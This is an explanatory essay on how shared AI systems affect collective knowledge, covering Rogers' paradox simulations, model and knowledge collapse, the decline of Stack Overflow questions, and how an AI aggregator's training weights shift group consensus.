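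When the AI's own learning took little effort but often failed, the population did worse, because the AI kept reaching wrong conclusions and passing them on to everyone who asked. Critical learners mostly avoided this harm. This seems a fairly strong argument for checking the AI's answers, since nobody can be sure in advance how good its discoveries will be in an unfamiliar area.

### What if using the AI makes people worse at learning?

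The assumption so far has been that using the AI, however often, doesn't change how good someone is at finding things out. Collins and colleagues dropped that assumption by multiplying an agent's chance of learning successfully by 0.9 each time the agent learned from the AI. This lowers the chance from 63% to about 37% after five uses and about 22% after ten.

Being critical learners didn't fully protect the agents in this experiment. When the AI's answer failed, they fell back on their own learning, which was now weaker, and the AI then learned their errors. The population settled at a lower level than critical learners reach without the penalty.

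Two changes to the simulation restored the higher level of knowledge. In one version, agents could also copy other people, which took more effort than asking the AI but didn't weaken them. Over time the population shifted towards learning from people, and its knowledge stayed high. In the other, agents began in the poor state and recovered after the simulation phased out the AI.

Both results are encouraging, but real societies may do worse. The agents shift toward learning from people because those who do so survive more often and pass the habit on. A person whose skills are fading may not notice, and using the AI is always easier in the moment. The figure of 0.9 is also an illustration, not a measurement. Collins and colleagues mention that an AI could instead act as a partner that makes people better at learning, but they didn't simulate this. If it does, AI would meet the condition under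 which Boyd and Richerson found that copying helps a population.

### Several AI systems and a router

People can now choose between AI systems. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) extended the simulation to three AI systems that learned from different groups. One matched the average of the people who had just copied, another the average of those who had just found out for themselves, and the third the average of everyone. The simulated people also differed in how good they were at learning.

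When people picked their sources at random, the population settled at 0.578, the same as without any AI. Having three systems instead of one made no difference by itself. Bhatt and colleagues then added a router, which tracks how well each source is doing and directs each person at each step to learn alone, copy a particular person or ask a particular AI. With the router, the population reached 0.926, even though people could copy only from those within five places of them and one of the AI systems was always unavailable.

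Finding out alone works less than two-thirds of the time, but 93% of people can be right. Once a few people have the right answer, a router that can identify them can send everyone else to them. The world changes in only one step out of a hundred, so the answer stays right for a long time.

It is difficult to know who they are. The router described by Bhatt and colleagues estimates how reliable a source is by counting its right and wrong answers, so somebody has to check which answers were right. The critical learner makes the same check, but here it is made centrally. That could be an advantage, because one good check would serve the whole population instead of each person having to make her own, but it would also make everyone dependent on one router. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that routing is worthwhile only if the sources differ in accuracy or cost. If three chatbots cost the same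 and make the same mistakes, choosing carefully among them is no better than choosing at random.

The same paper includes a study of 80 people answering multiple-choice maths questions. Participants could answer a question themselves or give up some of their points to hand it to an AI or another person. If they handed it over, they had to accept the answer they got.

| Condition | Correct answers |
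|---|---|
| No help available (pilot study) | about 60% |
| Free choice of when to hand over | 58% |
| Router suggests when to hand over | 61% |
| Router suggests, and a mistake forces a handover on the next question of that type | 65.2% |

When people could choose whether to ask for help, they judged poorly when to ask, and having help available did not improve their results. The differences are small, though, and better routing may not explain the best result. The AI beat the average person only on college-level questions, by 51% to 44%. Sending the average participant to the best source for each type of question would give about 62%, below the best result of 65.2%. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the threat of a forced handover made people more alert.

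The study used Llama-3-70B, which is now well out of date. With a current model, people would do best to hand over nearly all of these questions to the AI. The experiment also tested individuals, so it gives little support to the jump from 0.578 to 0.926, which comes only from the simulation.

### How much do the assumptions matter?

*Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* treats Rogers' paradox as a product of oversimplified agents. Rogers would hardly have objected, having listed four things the model leaves out:

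- Copiers don't favour people who are doing well.
- They don't favour useful behaviour either.
- Nobody improves on what they copied, so knowledge decays instead of accumulating.
- People choose how to learn without considering how good the available information is.

Human societies do all of these things to some extent, so they were probably well above Rogers' baseline before AI arrived. If AI makes it easier to find the best source or to build on it, society gains. If AI replaces the choice of a good teacher with the average of everyone, society could lose an advantage that Rogers' model doesn't include. The AI in the simulations does that averaging. Developers of real systems select their training data and have people rate the answers, so their average is at least weighted.

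The simulations also assume that there is one right way for everyone to behave. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that a single score hides differences between groups, and that real systems learn disproportionately from whoever supplies the most data. Even without such differences, the result changes in a more complex environment. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* models one in which nobody can learn everything and people can combine learning for themselves with copying. Copying then does raise the population's fitness, because people specialise. A plumber learns about plumbing herself and copies others when she does her taxes, while her accountant does the opposite. An AI that passes on what each of them knows best would be valuable to both.

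The paradox also depends on assuming that everyone has the same cost of learning. Le let that cost vary evenly between 0 and 0.6, which keeps the average at 0.3. In this version, the AI also wrote 30% of its successor's training text. People with low costs kept learning for themselves, everyone else asked the AI, and the average payoff settled at 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI. The learners were no better off than before, so the whole gain went to the people who find learning hardest. The claim that *nobody* gains is therefore the most fragile part of the paradox. But the AI's accuracy still depends on people's incentives. It settled at 81%, the level at which the learner with the highest cost would have done equally well by asking the AI.

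The model is too optimistic because it assumes that people notice when copying no longer benefits them and go back to finding things out themselves. That is why copying stops spreading when 12% of people are learners. If people notice late, or can't tell good answers from bad, the number of learners can keep falling. With 5% learners, the average payoff is 0.50 (last row of the first table), and the population is clearly worse off than if nobody had ever copied.

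The most outdated assumption is that the AI knows only what the average person knows. Better averaging doesn't resolve the paradox. When Le tried an AI that states whatever most of its training text says, people still ended up with 0.70. To sustain that, fresh human findings had to make up 32% of the training text instead of 12%, because the majority view is slow to reflect a change. Knowledge from outside the loop of people and AI learning from each other does help. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports an experiment in which groups that could learn from a machine's discovery were still earning more, four generations later, than groups that couldn't.

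In the worked example, an AI that found out 90% of answers for itself would be worth 0.90 to everyone, more than the best mix of human learners and copiers can achieve. Nobody would have a reason to learn alone. This could well happen in programming or mathematics, where an AI can test its own answers. It is much less likely for questions such as whether a new drug is making patients dizzy or which local clinic has stopped taking bookings, because the AI depends on somebody finding out and writing it down. So a shared AI could leave people much better informed about some subjects while Rogers' paradox still holds for others.

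## Who supplies the new knowledge that a shared AI passes on?

Most research on how AI models lose knowledge examines how much fresh human text a model needs and assumes that people will keep writing it. But asking an AI now takes less effort than finding things out, so people may produce less new knowledge to write about. Three recent studies model how the supply of new knowledge depends on people's incentives, and activity on question-and-answer sites gives some evidence on whether that supply is already shrinking.

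### Lost knowledge and outdated knowledge

Model collapse is the loss of knowledge, starting with rare knowledge, in models trained on the output of earlier models. Le argues that copying loses knowledge in two ways. A lossy copy leaves something out, as when someone skips a line while copying a recipe. An outdated copy matches the original, but what it describes has since changed, as when a shop listed in an address book has moved.

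To measure lossy copying, Le trained a very simple word-prediction model on about 30,000 words of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and had it generate a text of the same length. Le then trained the next model on that text and repeated this for 12 generations. A word that appears only once or twice can easily be missing from the next text by chance, and then no later model can learn it. The final text had only 20% as many rare words as the first. This rose to 49% when 10% of each generation's text was fresh text by Darwin, and to 75% when 30% was. Keeping all the earlier texts prevented the loss entirely.

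An archive is therefore a good defence against lossy copying, but it doesn't help with facts that have changed since they were recorded. Le tested this with 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. The training text used 16 different phrasings to state where people lived, and mentioned some people hundreds of times and others about once. Le trained successive generations of OPT-125m, a small language model from 2022, and between generations each person had a fixed chance of moving to another city. Each generation trained on a mixture of fresh text, which gave people's current cities, and text written by the previous generation.

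Le ran two versions. In one, every generation started from the original OPT-125m. In the other, each generation continued from the previous one and kept what it had learned. The table shows the results when 30% of the text was fresh, alongside those of a comparison model that had only fresh text.

| Chance of moving, per generation | Restarted: right | Restarted: old address | Inherited: right | Inherited: old address | Only fresh text: right |
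|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

When nobody moved, the models gave many wrong answers but no outdated addresses, because all the errors came from poor copying. As people moved more often, accuracy fell and the models gave outdated addresses more often. Inheriting knowledge was a large advantage when nobody moved, even over a model with only fresh text, but it also preserved outdated addresses when people did move.

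The models were tiny and each condition had three runs, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The distinction probably still applies to them. When Le repeated the exercise with abstracts of computer science papers from 2023 to 2026, replacing the abstracts with newer ones at every generation made little difference, because new papers mostly add to old ones without making them false. A shared AI that relies on copied text should therefore become outdated much faster on opening hours than on chemistry.

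### How many people have to keep learning?

In the earlier worked example, finding something out cost *c* = 0.3 and each fact had a *u* = 5% chance of changing per round. Copying spread until only about 12% of people were still learning for themselves. Le's model adds a complication that doesn't arise when people copy each other, which is that part of the next AI's training text comes straight from the current AI. If *s* is that part and *h* is the share of people who learn for themselves, the fresh share of the text is

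*f* = (1 − *s*)*h*,

because everyone else writes down what the AI told them. An answer from the AI is right if the fact hasn't changed since training and the text behind the answer was either fresh or a copy of a right answer. With perfect copying, the AI's accuracy *a* settles where

*a* = (1 − *u*)[*f* + (1 − *f*)*a*].

People who ask the AI earn *a* on average, and people who learn earn 1 − *c*. As before, people switch to whichever pays more until the two are equal, so *a* = 1 − *c* and the AI is right 70% of the time. Substituting 1 − *c* for *a* and solving for *h* gives

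*h* = *u*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*c*(1 − *u*)(1 − *s*)].

More text written by the AI doesn't change the 70%, but it does increase the number of people who have to keep learning.

| Training text written by the AI | Learners, if learning costs everyone 0.3 | AI's accuracy | Learners, if costs range from 0 to 0.6 | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.3% | 70% | about 27% | 84% |
| 30% | 17.5% | 70% | about 32% | 81% |
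| 60% | 30.7% | 70% | about 40% | 76% |

If the AI wrote more than about 88% of the text, it could not reach 70% even if everyone kept learning, and nobody would have a reason to ask it. Lossy copying also raises the share of people who have to keep learning. If people write all the text and each copy has a 10% chance of losing the fact, that share rises from 12% to 29%. It would be 19% even if facts never changed.

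When learning is harder for some people than for others, those who find it hardest still gain from the AI, but less as it writes more of the text. The population then needs learners who find the work harder, and they keep learning only if the AI is less reliable.

### When does it pay to check?

If a check costs 0.05, the average payoff for someone who checks the AI's answers, and learns for herself when they are wrong, is

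1 − 0.05 − 0.3(1 − *a*).

When the AI is right 70% of the time, checking yields 0.86, compared with 0.70 for only asking or only learning. Checking therefore spreads. Whatever the checkers write is correct, so the AI improves until it is right about 93% of the time. At that point, checking and simply asking both yield 0.93.

This state is stable. If the AI's accuracy fell to 90%, checking would have a higher payoff than asking (0.92 against 0.90), so more people would check and accuracy would recover. If accuracy rose to 95%, asking would have the higher payoff (0.95 against 0.935), so some people would stop checking and accuracy would fall again. At this equilibrium, about 68% of people check if people write all the training text, and about 98% check if the AI writes 30% of it. If the AI writes 60%, everyone checks, but its accuracy only reaches 88% and the average payoff is about 0.915.

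Checking beats learning from scratch only if the effort it takes is below *c*(1 − *c*), which is 0.21 here. Above that, the population returns to 0.70. Le concludes that tools for verifying an answer against a source keep up the quality of future models as well as helping the user. This seems right, provided the source draws on some observation of the world. A link to a page that another AI wrote would make the user feel that she had checked but add no new knowledge. Nobody has yet tested the prediction with real users.

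### Why better advice can make people worse off

Each fact in Le's model is independent of the others. Knowledge collapse is the decline of a community's shared knowledge because people stop doing the learning that feeds it. It becomes more serious when people need shared knowledge to make sense of other information. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, which are of little use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

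People usually acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to get her own program working, but she also learns something that would help other programmers. That benefit to others is an externality, so it doesn't affect how hard she works. If an AI fixes the bug for her, she no longer needs to do that work, so she doesn't learn the general lesson.

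In the simplest version, a person's average payoff is

*G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − *e*^α ÷ α.

*X* is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and *Y* is the precision of the person's knowledge of her own situation. *G* converts a precision into the chance that a guess is close enough to the truth. The last term is the burden of her effort, *e*. Her effort and the AI's advice both add to *Y*, but only human effort adds to *X*. Part of *X* is lost every period because the world changes. The table uses illustrative numbers in these equations to show where the community ends up in the long run.

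| Precision of the AI's advice | Effort | Right about the general question | Right about own situation | Right about both | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.27 | 86% | 62% | 53% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 73% | 89% | 65% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 57% | 97% | 55% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 42% | 99% | 42% | 0.42 |

(The table uses α = 2, a starting precision of 0.5 about one's own situation, a variance of 0.25 for each period's change in the world and a community of size 10, with the other constants set to 1.)

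Moderately good advice helps a great deal. Beyond a certain point, better advice adds little, because people are already nearly always right about their own situation, while the loss of general knowledge keeps getting worse. The harm takes time to appear, because people still have the old stock of general knowledge when the AI arrives. In the first period with an AI of precision 6, 85% of people get both questions right. A pair study done then would find a large improvement over 53%, even though the share later falls to 42%.

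General knowledge declines in this example but doesn't vanish. Whether it can vanish depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how much people change their effort when the reward for it changes. With an elasticity of 1, as in the table, a 10% smaller reward reduces effort by about 10%. With an elasticity of 5, it reduces effort by about 41%.

The critical elasticity is 4. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, it also cuts the effort people actually make to an eighth, so knowledge keeps falling until none is left. A community that starts with enough general knowledge can avoid this, but better AI advice raises the amount it needs, and beyond some level of accuracy no starting amount is enough. More effective pooling of what people learn has the opposite effect, and in this model it always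 makes people better off.

### Would everyone really stop learning?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the externality is real but point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. The elasticity probably differs a lot between fields. Doctors and engineers have licences, liability and reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to give up their training because a machine answers well. Someone filling in a tax form has no such reason to learn tax law. Kallel and El Louadi also mention the long history of similar alarms, starting with Socrates' warning that writing would ruin people's memories. That history should somewhat lower confidence in the prediction of collapse, though they concede that earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted people's reasoning, whereas AI can replace it.

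Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no older experts, because everyone in it is identical and lives for one period. Human communities have always included people whose main work is passing on what they know. These people are rewarded when those they teach succeed, so they still have a reason to contribute when an AI helps novices with their own problems. Even a few such people would keep general knowledge from falling to zero.

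A small, steady contribution of this kind makes a large difference. In the example with precision 6, an inflow worth about 1% of what people contributed before the AI would raise the average payoff from 0.42 back to 0.50, its level without AI. An inflow of about 8% would raise it to 0.64, as in the best row of the table. These percentages depend heavily on the illustrative numbers, but the reason they are so small is fairly general. When personal advice is nearly perfect and general knowledge is scarce, a little more general knowledge is very valuable.

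Robbins' argument is strong against complete collapse but weaker against a slow decline. Today's older experts learned as novices by working through problems themselves. If AI now does that work, the supply of experienced teachers will start to run out in a few decades.

### A social dilemma

In Le's basic model, people end up where they started. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes how they could end up worse off than if the AI had never existed. In its model, two people produce something together and share its value equally. Each can do the work personally, leave it to an AI, or do nothing.

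Suppose two people work as partners. Each person's work adds 4.5 units of value, split equally between them, and takes effort worth 2 units. If both work, each nets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Using the AI instead takes effort worth only 1.5 units, and when hardly anyone uses it, its work is as good as a person's. As more people use it, more of its training text comes from AI, and the value of its work falls by 2 units times the share of people using it.

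| People using the AI | Value of AI work | Payoff for doing the work personally | Payoff for using the AI | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.5 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 4.25 | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The first users gain half a unit each. The average payoff peaks when one person in eight uses the AI, but using it is still more rewarding than working, so its use spreads to half the population. By then everyone gets 2.25, including those who never used it. They lose because the partner bears half of the fall in quality, and the person who chose the AI doesn't take that half into account.

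The outcome depends on the task. If quality falls by only 0.4 when everyone uses the AI, everyone still uses it and gains 0.1. For tasks that nobody would do otherwise, such as transcribing a routine meeting, the AI helps even if its quality falls a lot. In the model, people who get used to the AI for routine work also keep using it where it does harm.

Baumann and colleagues prove that people are worse off whenever a task they would have done anyway ends up with a stable mixture of human and AI work. They infer that such a mixture is a sign of harm rather than healthy cooperation, but this goes too far. In their model, AI and human work are interchangeable, so people mix them only once the AI's quality has dropped far enough to cancel its lower cost. In real life, a mixture may mean that people and AI are good at different parts of a job. The result also depends on the AI getting worse as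 more people use it, and Le's experiments suggest that developers can prevent much of that decline by keeping older text and adding fresh text.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

All three models predict that people will do less of the learning that others benefit from. The clearest place to check this is Stack Overflow, where programmers have asked and answered questions in public since 2008. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts from the site's public database.

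| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

Before ChatGPT, the number of questions on the site had already almost halved in under nine years. Many programmers blame the site's culture, in which moderators quickly closed questions as duplicates and were often harsh with beginners. But these old problems can't plausibly explain a fall to 969 questions in September 2026, because there would still have been about 82,000 if the decline had continued at its average pace from 2014 to ChatGPT's release, and about 62,000 at twice that pace. Meanwhile, the share of programmers in the site's surveys who used AI tools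 rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

More careful estimates cover only the early part of the fall. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms, including ones in places with restricted access to ChatGPT. They found a drop of about a quarter within six months, according to Kallel and El Louadi. This comparison accounts for trends that affected all the platforms, but not for anything that happened only to Stack Overflow.

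On a smaller sister site for Ethereum, a blockchain platform, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer grew, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But the most experienced members' share of accepted answers had already dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, so AI can't have started the loss of experts.

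Fewer questions needn't mean less new knowledge, since many questions repeated old ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI to classify 54,600 Stack Overflow questions by difficulty. Basic questions made up 33.5% of the total before generative AI and 6.7% three years later. Applying those shares to the monthly totals suggests that harder questions also fell by about 95%, from roughly 73,000 in November 2022 to about 3,900 in December 2025. Some people take the smaller share of basic questions as good news because chatbots are handling the easy cases, but that reading leaves out the drop in harder questions.

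Evidence on who left is mixed. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research that found the early decline was mostly among newer users, while experienced contributors stayed. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching, a University of Auckland researcher, followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Both findings could be true if beginners left first and experts then left because they had fewer people to help.

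Some of the remaining answers come from AI. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) found that words typical of language models became more common in answers after ChatGPT's release, especially on sites with a lot of code. Part of the increase came from regular authors who had posted both before and after the release. In Le's terms, both the total amount of this text and the fresh share of it are shrinking.

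Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may still be doing the same reasoning, but in private chats and company wikis. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community similarly argues that a change in how people access knowledge doesn't mean the knowledge has disappeared. An AI developer may be able to train on private chats, so some of the knowledge could still reach future models. But it would no longer be available to everyone, because neither a programmer with the same problem two years later nor a rival AI company can search someone else's chat history.

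### Reddit and Wikipedia

In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested whether people have stopped asking each other for help altogether, as the collapse of Stack Overflow might suggest. They studied Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities, and compared 26 communities where people ask for practical advice on subjects such as law, money and health with 90 hobby communities where a chatbot is a poor substitute. Their main comparison set December 2021 through May 2022 against the same months a year later.

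Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. The increase in AI-written posts was also too small to conceal a fall of the size that earlier research had reported. According to detection software, the share of AI-written posts rose by only 2–3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities, and concealing such a fall would have required a difference of about 5 points.

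Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. They often found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because activity in different types of community had been diverging for years. Posts to communities for idle curiosity, for example, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but had already been falling at about that rate. These earlier trends are a good reason to distrust modest estimates made without a proper comparison group, but they do little to explain a 99% fall on Stack Overflow. The main comparison also ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI than now.

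The evidence on Wikipedia is weaker. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reviews studies that loosely suggest page views fell after ChatGPT's release, particularly for articles similar to what ChatGPT would write, but the direct effect of language models remains uncertain. In one study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite, Google's AI-written search summaries raised the number of comments in Reddit communities by 12%, but *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) did not find a similar benefit for Wikipedia. Losing readers affects the supply of knowledge only if some of them would have become editors.

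*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) estimates contributions more directly, by fitting a growth model to Wikipedia's monthly new pages, active editors and page views. The estimated contribution of human editors to growth fell from 0.70 before ChatGPT to 0.22 afterwards, while that of AI rose from almost nothing to 0.96. These estimates fit well with a shift from human to AI contributions, but the AI's contribution is inferred from the site's growth, not from a count of AI-written pages. Each period also covers only 33 months, so other changes at Wikipedia could have produced a similar pattern.

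### Knowledge that AI systems find for themselves

In all the models, new knowledge comes from people. By late 2026 this assumption was false in mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. People still chose the roughly 4,000 problems given to the model, but a single prompt was enough for most of them, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

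Kallel and El Louadi made this objection in July, before those results, citing the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold as an example. In their view, the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They also say that AI can help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a programmer's quick fix into clear documentation.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI discoveries in an extension of their model, where the discoveries raise the stock of general knowledge and prevent it from falling to zero. Better personal advice still lowers the stock, but only when the amount that AI discovers is held constant. In practice, the same technical progress is likely to improve both AI's advice and its ability to make discoveries. The earlier calculation about older experts also applies to AI discoveries, because the equations treat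 any steady inflow of knowledge the same way. If AI discoveries amounted to even a tenth of what people used to contribute, the community in the example would be better off than at any point in the table.

Le's formula leads to a similar conclusion, since its result doesn't depend on who supplies the fresh share of the training text. If 5% of facts changed per round, an AI that worked out 12% of them afresh each round would be right 70% of the time with no human learners. At 30% it would be right 85% of the time, and at 50%, about 90%. People could stop learning those facts for themselves and be better off, although they would then depend entirely on the AI's checks.

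The decline of Stack Overflow is therefore less worrying than it looks, because programming is one of the subjects in which an AI can test its own answers. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the knowledge-collapse model's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped sharing what they learn. So far the opposite has happened in programming, where AI systems have become much better as people left Stack Overflow. They may still be benefiting from its archive, so a better test would be how well they handle software released since the number of questions fell.

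Some knowledge has to come from people who experience something and report it, such as tenants whose landlord has started keeping deposits. The Reddit results are mildly reassuring about this kind of knowledge, since people kept posting about their health, money and legal troubles in the months after ChatGPT's release. They may post less now that a chatbot can advise them in private, and each of them would lose almost nothing by keeping the answer to themselves.

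## Whose beliefs does a shared AI spread, and are several systems better than one?

The models of copying measure how many people in a population have the right answer, but not whose answers the others adopted. Groups often see different parts of the world, and an AI that learns from all of them has to give each group's beliefs some weight. If it gives one group's beliefs too much weight, everyone who consults it ends up closer to that group's view than the evidence warrants.

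### Learning by averaging

Most of the theory here builds on a simple account of how beliefs spread, published by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974. In DeGroot learning, everyone starts with an estimate of some quantity. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to:

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*).

Here *p*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s belief in round *t*, and *T*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that *i* gives to *j*. If everyone is connected, directly or through other people, all beliefs converge under mild conditions on one number, the consensus. The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and some people's estimates usually count for more than others'.

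Suppose two groups are trying to work out how long a new flu lasts, and the majority is twice the size of the minority. People in the majority have seen cases lasting 6 days on average, and people in the minority have seen cases lasting 9. If everyone's evidence is equally good, the best combined estimate is the average across all the people, 7 days. The majority's fair weight is therefore its share of the population, 0.667.

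People mostly talk to others in their own group, a tendency called homophily. A homophily of 5 means two people in the same group are five times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. If everyone gives all their contacts equal attention, beliefs develop as follows.

| Round | Majority's estimate (days) | Minority's estimate (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 6.27 | 8.14 |
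| 2 | 6.44 | 7.61 |
| 5 | 6.66 | 6.94 |
| In the end | 6.72 | 6.72 |

The consensus is 6.72 days instead of 7, so the majority's weight is 0.759. Each member of the larger group has more influence, even though nobody is stubborn or dishonest, because they have 11 contacts for every 7 that a minority member has, and each contact listens to them. The larger group also has twice as many members, so its influence is 2 × 11 = 22 against the minority's 7, and its share of the total is 22 ÷ 29 = 0.759.

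### Adding an AI that averages everyone

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI aggregator to this process, meaning a system that averages people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. (Two of them, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, also worked on the knowledge-collapse model.) Two equations describe it:

*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρa*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*t*)

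*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *β*ᵢ) Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ(*t*) + *β*ᵢ*a*(*t*)

The first gives the AI's output, *a*. The training weight *α*ᵢ measures how much person *i*'s beliefs count in the data, and the weights add up to 1. They can be unequal because some groups write more, get more attention online or have more of their lives on record, or because the developer adjusts the data deliberately. The parameter *ρ* is the share of its previous output that the AI keeps each round, so a low *ρ* means fast updating.

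The second equation is DeGroot learning with the AI as an extra contact. Reliance, *β*ᵢ, is the share of attention that person *i* gives to the AI.

In the flu example, suppose that everyone's reliance is 0.5 and that *ρ* is also 0.5.

| AI's training weight on the majority | Majority's final weight | Consensus (days) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.759 | 6.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.861 | 6.42 |
| 0.667 (its share of the population) | 0.692 | 6.92 |
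| 0.632 | 0.667 | 7.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.425 | 7.72 |

An AI that draws 90% of its training weight from the majority more than doubles the distortion, while one that represents the groups in proportion to their size removes nearly three quarters of it. This reduction is the basic argument for a shared system. A majority member hears the minority in only 1 of 11 conversations, but the minority's views make up a third of what the proportional AI draws on.

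The remaining distortion comes from people still talking to each other. When both groups rely on the AI equally, the formula in the paper reduces to a mixture, which in this example is

majority's final weight = 0.726 × training weight + 0.274 × 0.759.

To get exactly 0.667, the developer has to under-represent the majority slightly, with a training weight of 0.632. But any weight between about 0.505 and 0.759 brings this population closer to the truth than it would be without the AI.

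### Is there a training weight that works everywhere?

A developer doesn't know how segregated a society is or how much each group will rely on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that improve learning across a whole range of environments. Their main theorem says that there is a threshold for *ρ*, and that it separates two cases:

- If *ρ* is below the threshold (fast updating), almost no training weights improve learning in all the environments considered. In mathematical terms, the set of weights that do so has measure zero, so a weight picked at random would have no chance of being in it.
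- If *ρ* is above the threshold (slow updating), a range of training weights improves learning in all of them.

The environments include every combination of reliance between 0 and 1 for the two groups, and a wide range of homophily. With a majority twice the minority's size, the homophily range must start above 4 and end above 40. The proof shows that the threshold is at least 0.5, but it can be much higher. For homophily from 5 to 41, the paper's formulas give a threshold of about 0.98, so the AI may replace at most about 2% of its output each round. At *ρ* = 0.99, training weights from about 0.58 to 0.69 work.

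This test is hard to pass because one group may rely on the AI more than the other. If both groups rely on it equally, the majority's final weight always lies between the training weight and the weight the majority would have had without AI. Matching the training weight to the population then helps at any updating speed and any level of homophily. It can fail to help when one group uses the AI much more than the other, as this table shows for the flu example with a training weight of 0.667.

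| Who relies on the AI | Majority's final weight |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.759 |
| Both groups (0.5 each) | 0.692 |
| Only the majority (0.5) | 0.652 |
| Only the minority (0.5) | 0.789 |

When only the minority uses the AI, its members hear far more of the majority's views than they would from their own contacts, while the majority hears no more of the minority's views. In this case, even an AI that represents everyone fairly makes the outcome less fair. This is worrying if, for example, a small language community depends on a chatbot because it has few sources of its own.

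Slow updating helps because the AI's first output comes from what people believed before they had talked to each other. Changing slowly preserves that independent evidence, while an AI that changes quickly keeps absorbing beliefs that the network and the AI itself have already distorted. Slow updating also makes the choice of training weights matter more. In the flu example, slowing the updates by raising *ρ* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the majority's final weight from 0.692 to 0.675 if the AI represents the population, but raises it from 0.861 to 0.887 if the AI draws 90% of its training weight from the majority.

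The theorem is a weak argument for updating real systems less often. In this model, each person receives evidence once, at the start, and the truth never changes, so an old answer is never out of date. In the simulations of Rogers' paradox, infrequent updates left people worse off when the world changed quickly. The theorem is probably a better argument for developers to look for evidence that people gathered independently of the AI, however often they update their systems.

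The training weights of a real chatbot are also hard to determine. They depend on who writes online, which text the developer keeps and whom it hires to rate answers, and they may differ from one subject to the next. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest experiments to test whether changing the weights has the predicted effects in practice.

### Why favouring the minority can backfire

When groups talk mostly among themselves and the majority ends up with too much influence, giving the minority extra weight in training can overcorrect. In the example above, a training weight of 0.3 on the majority lowers its final weight to 0.425, which is further from 0.667 than the 0.759 it had without AI.

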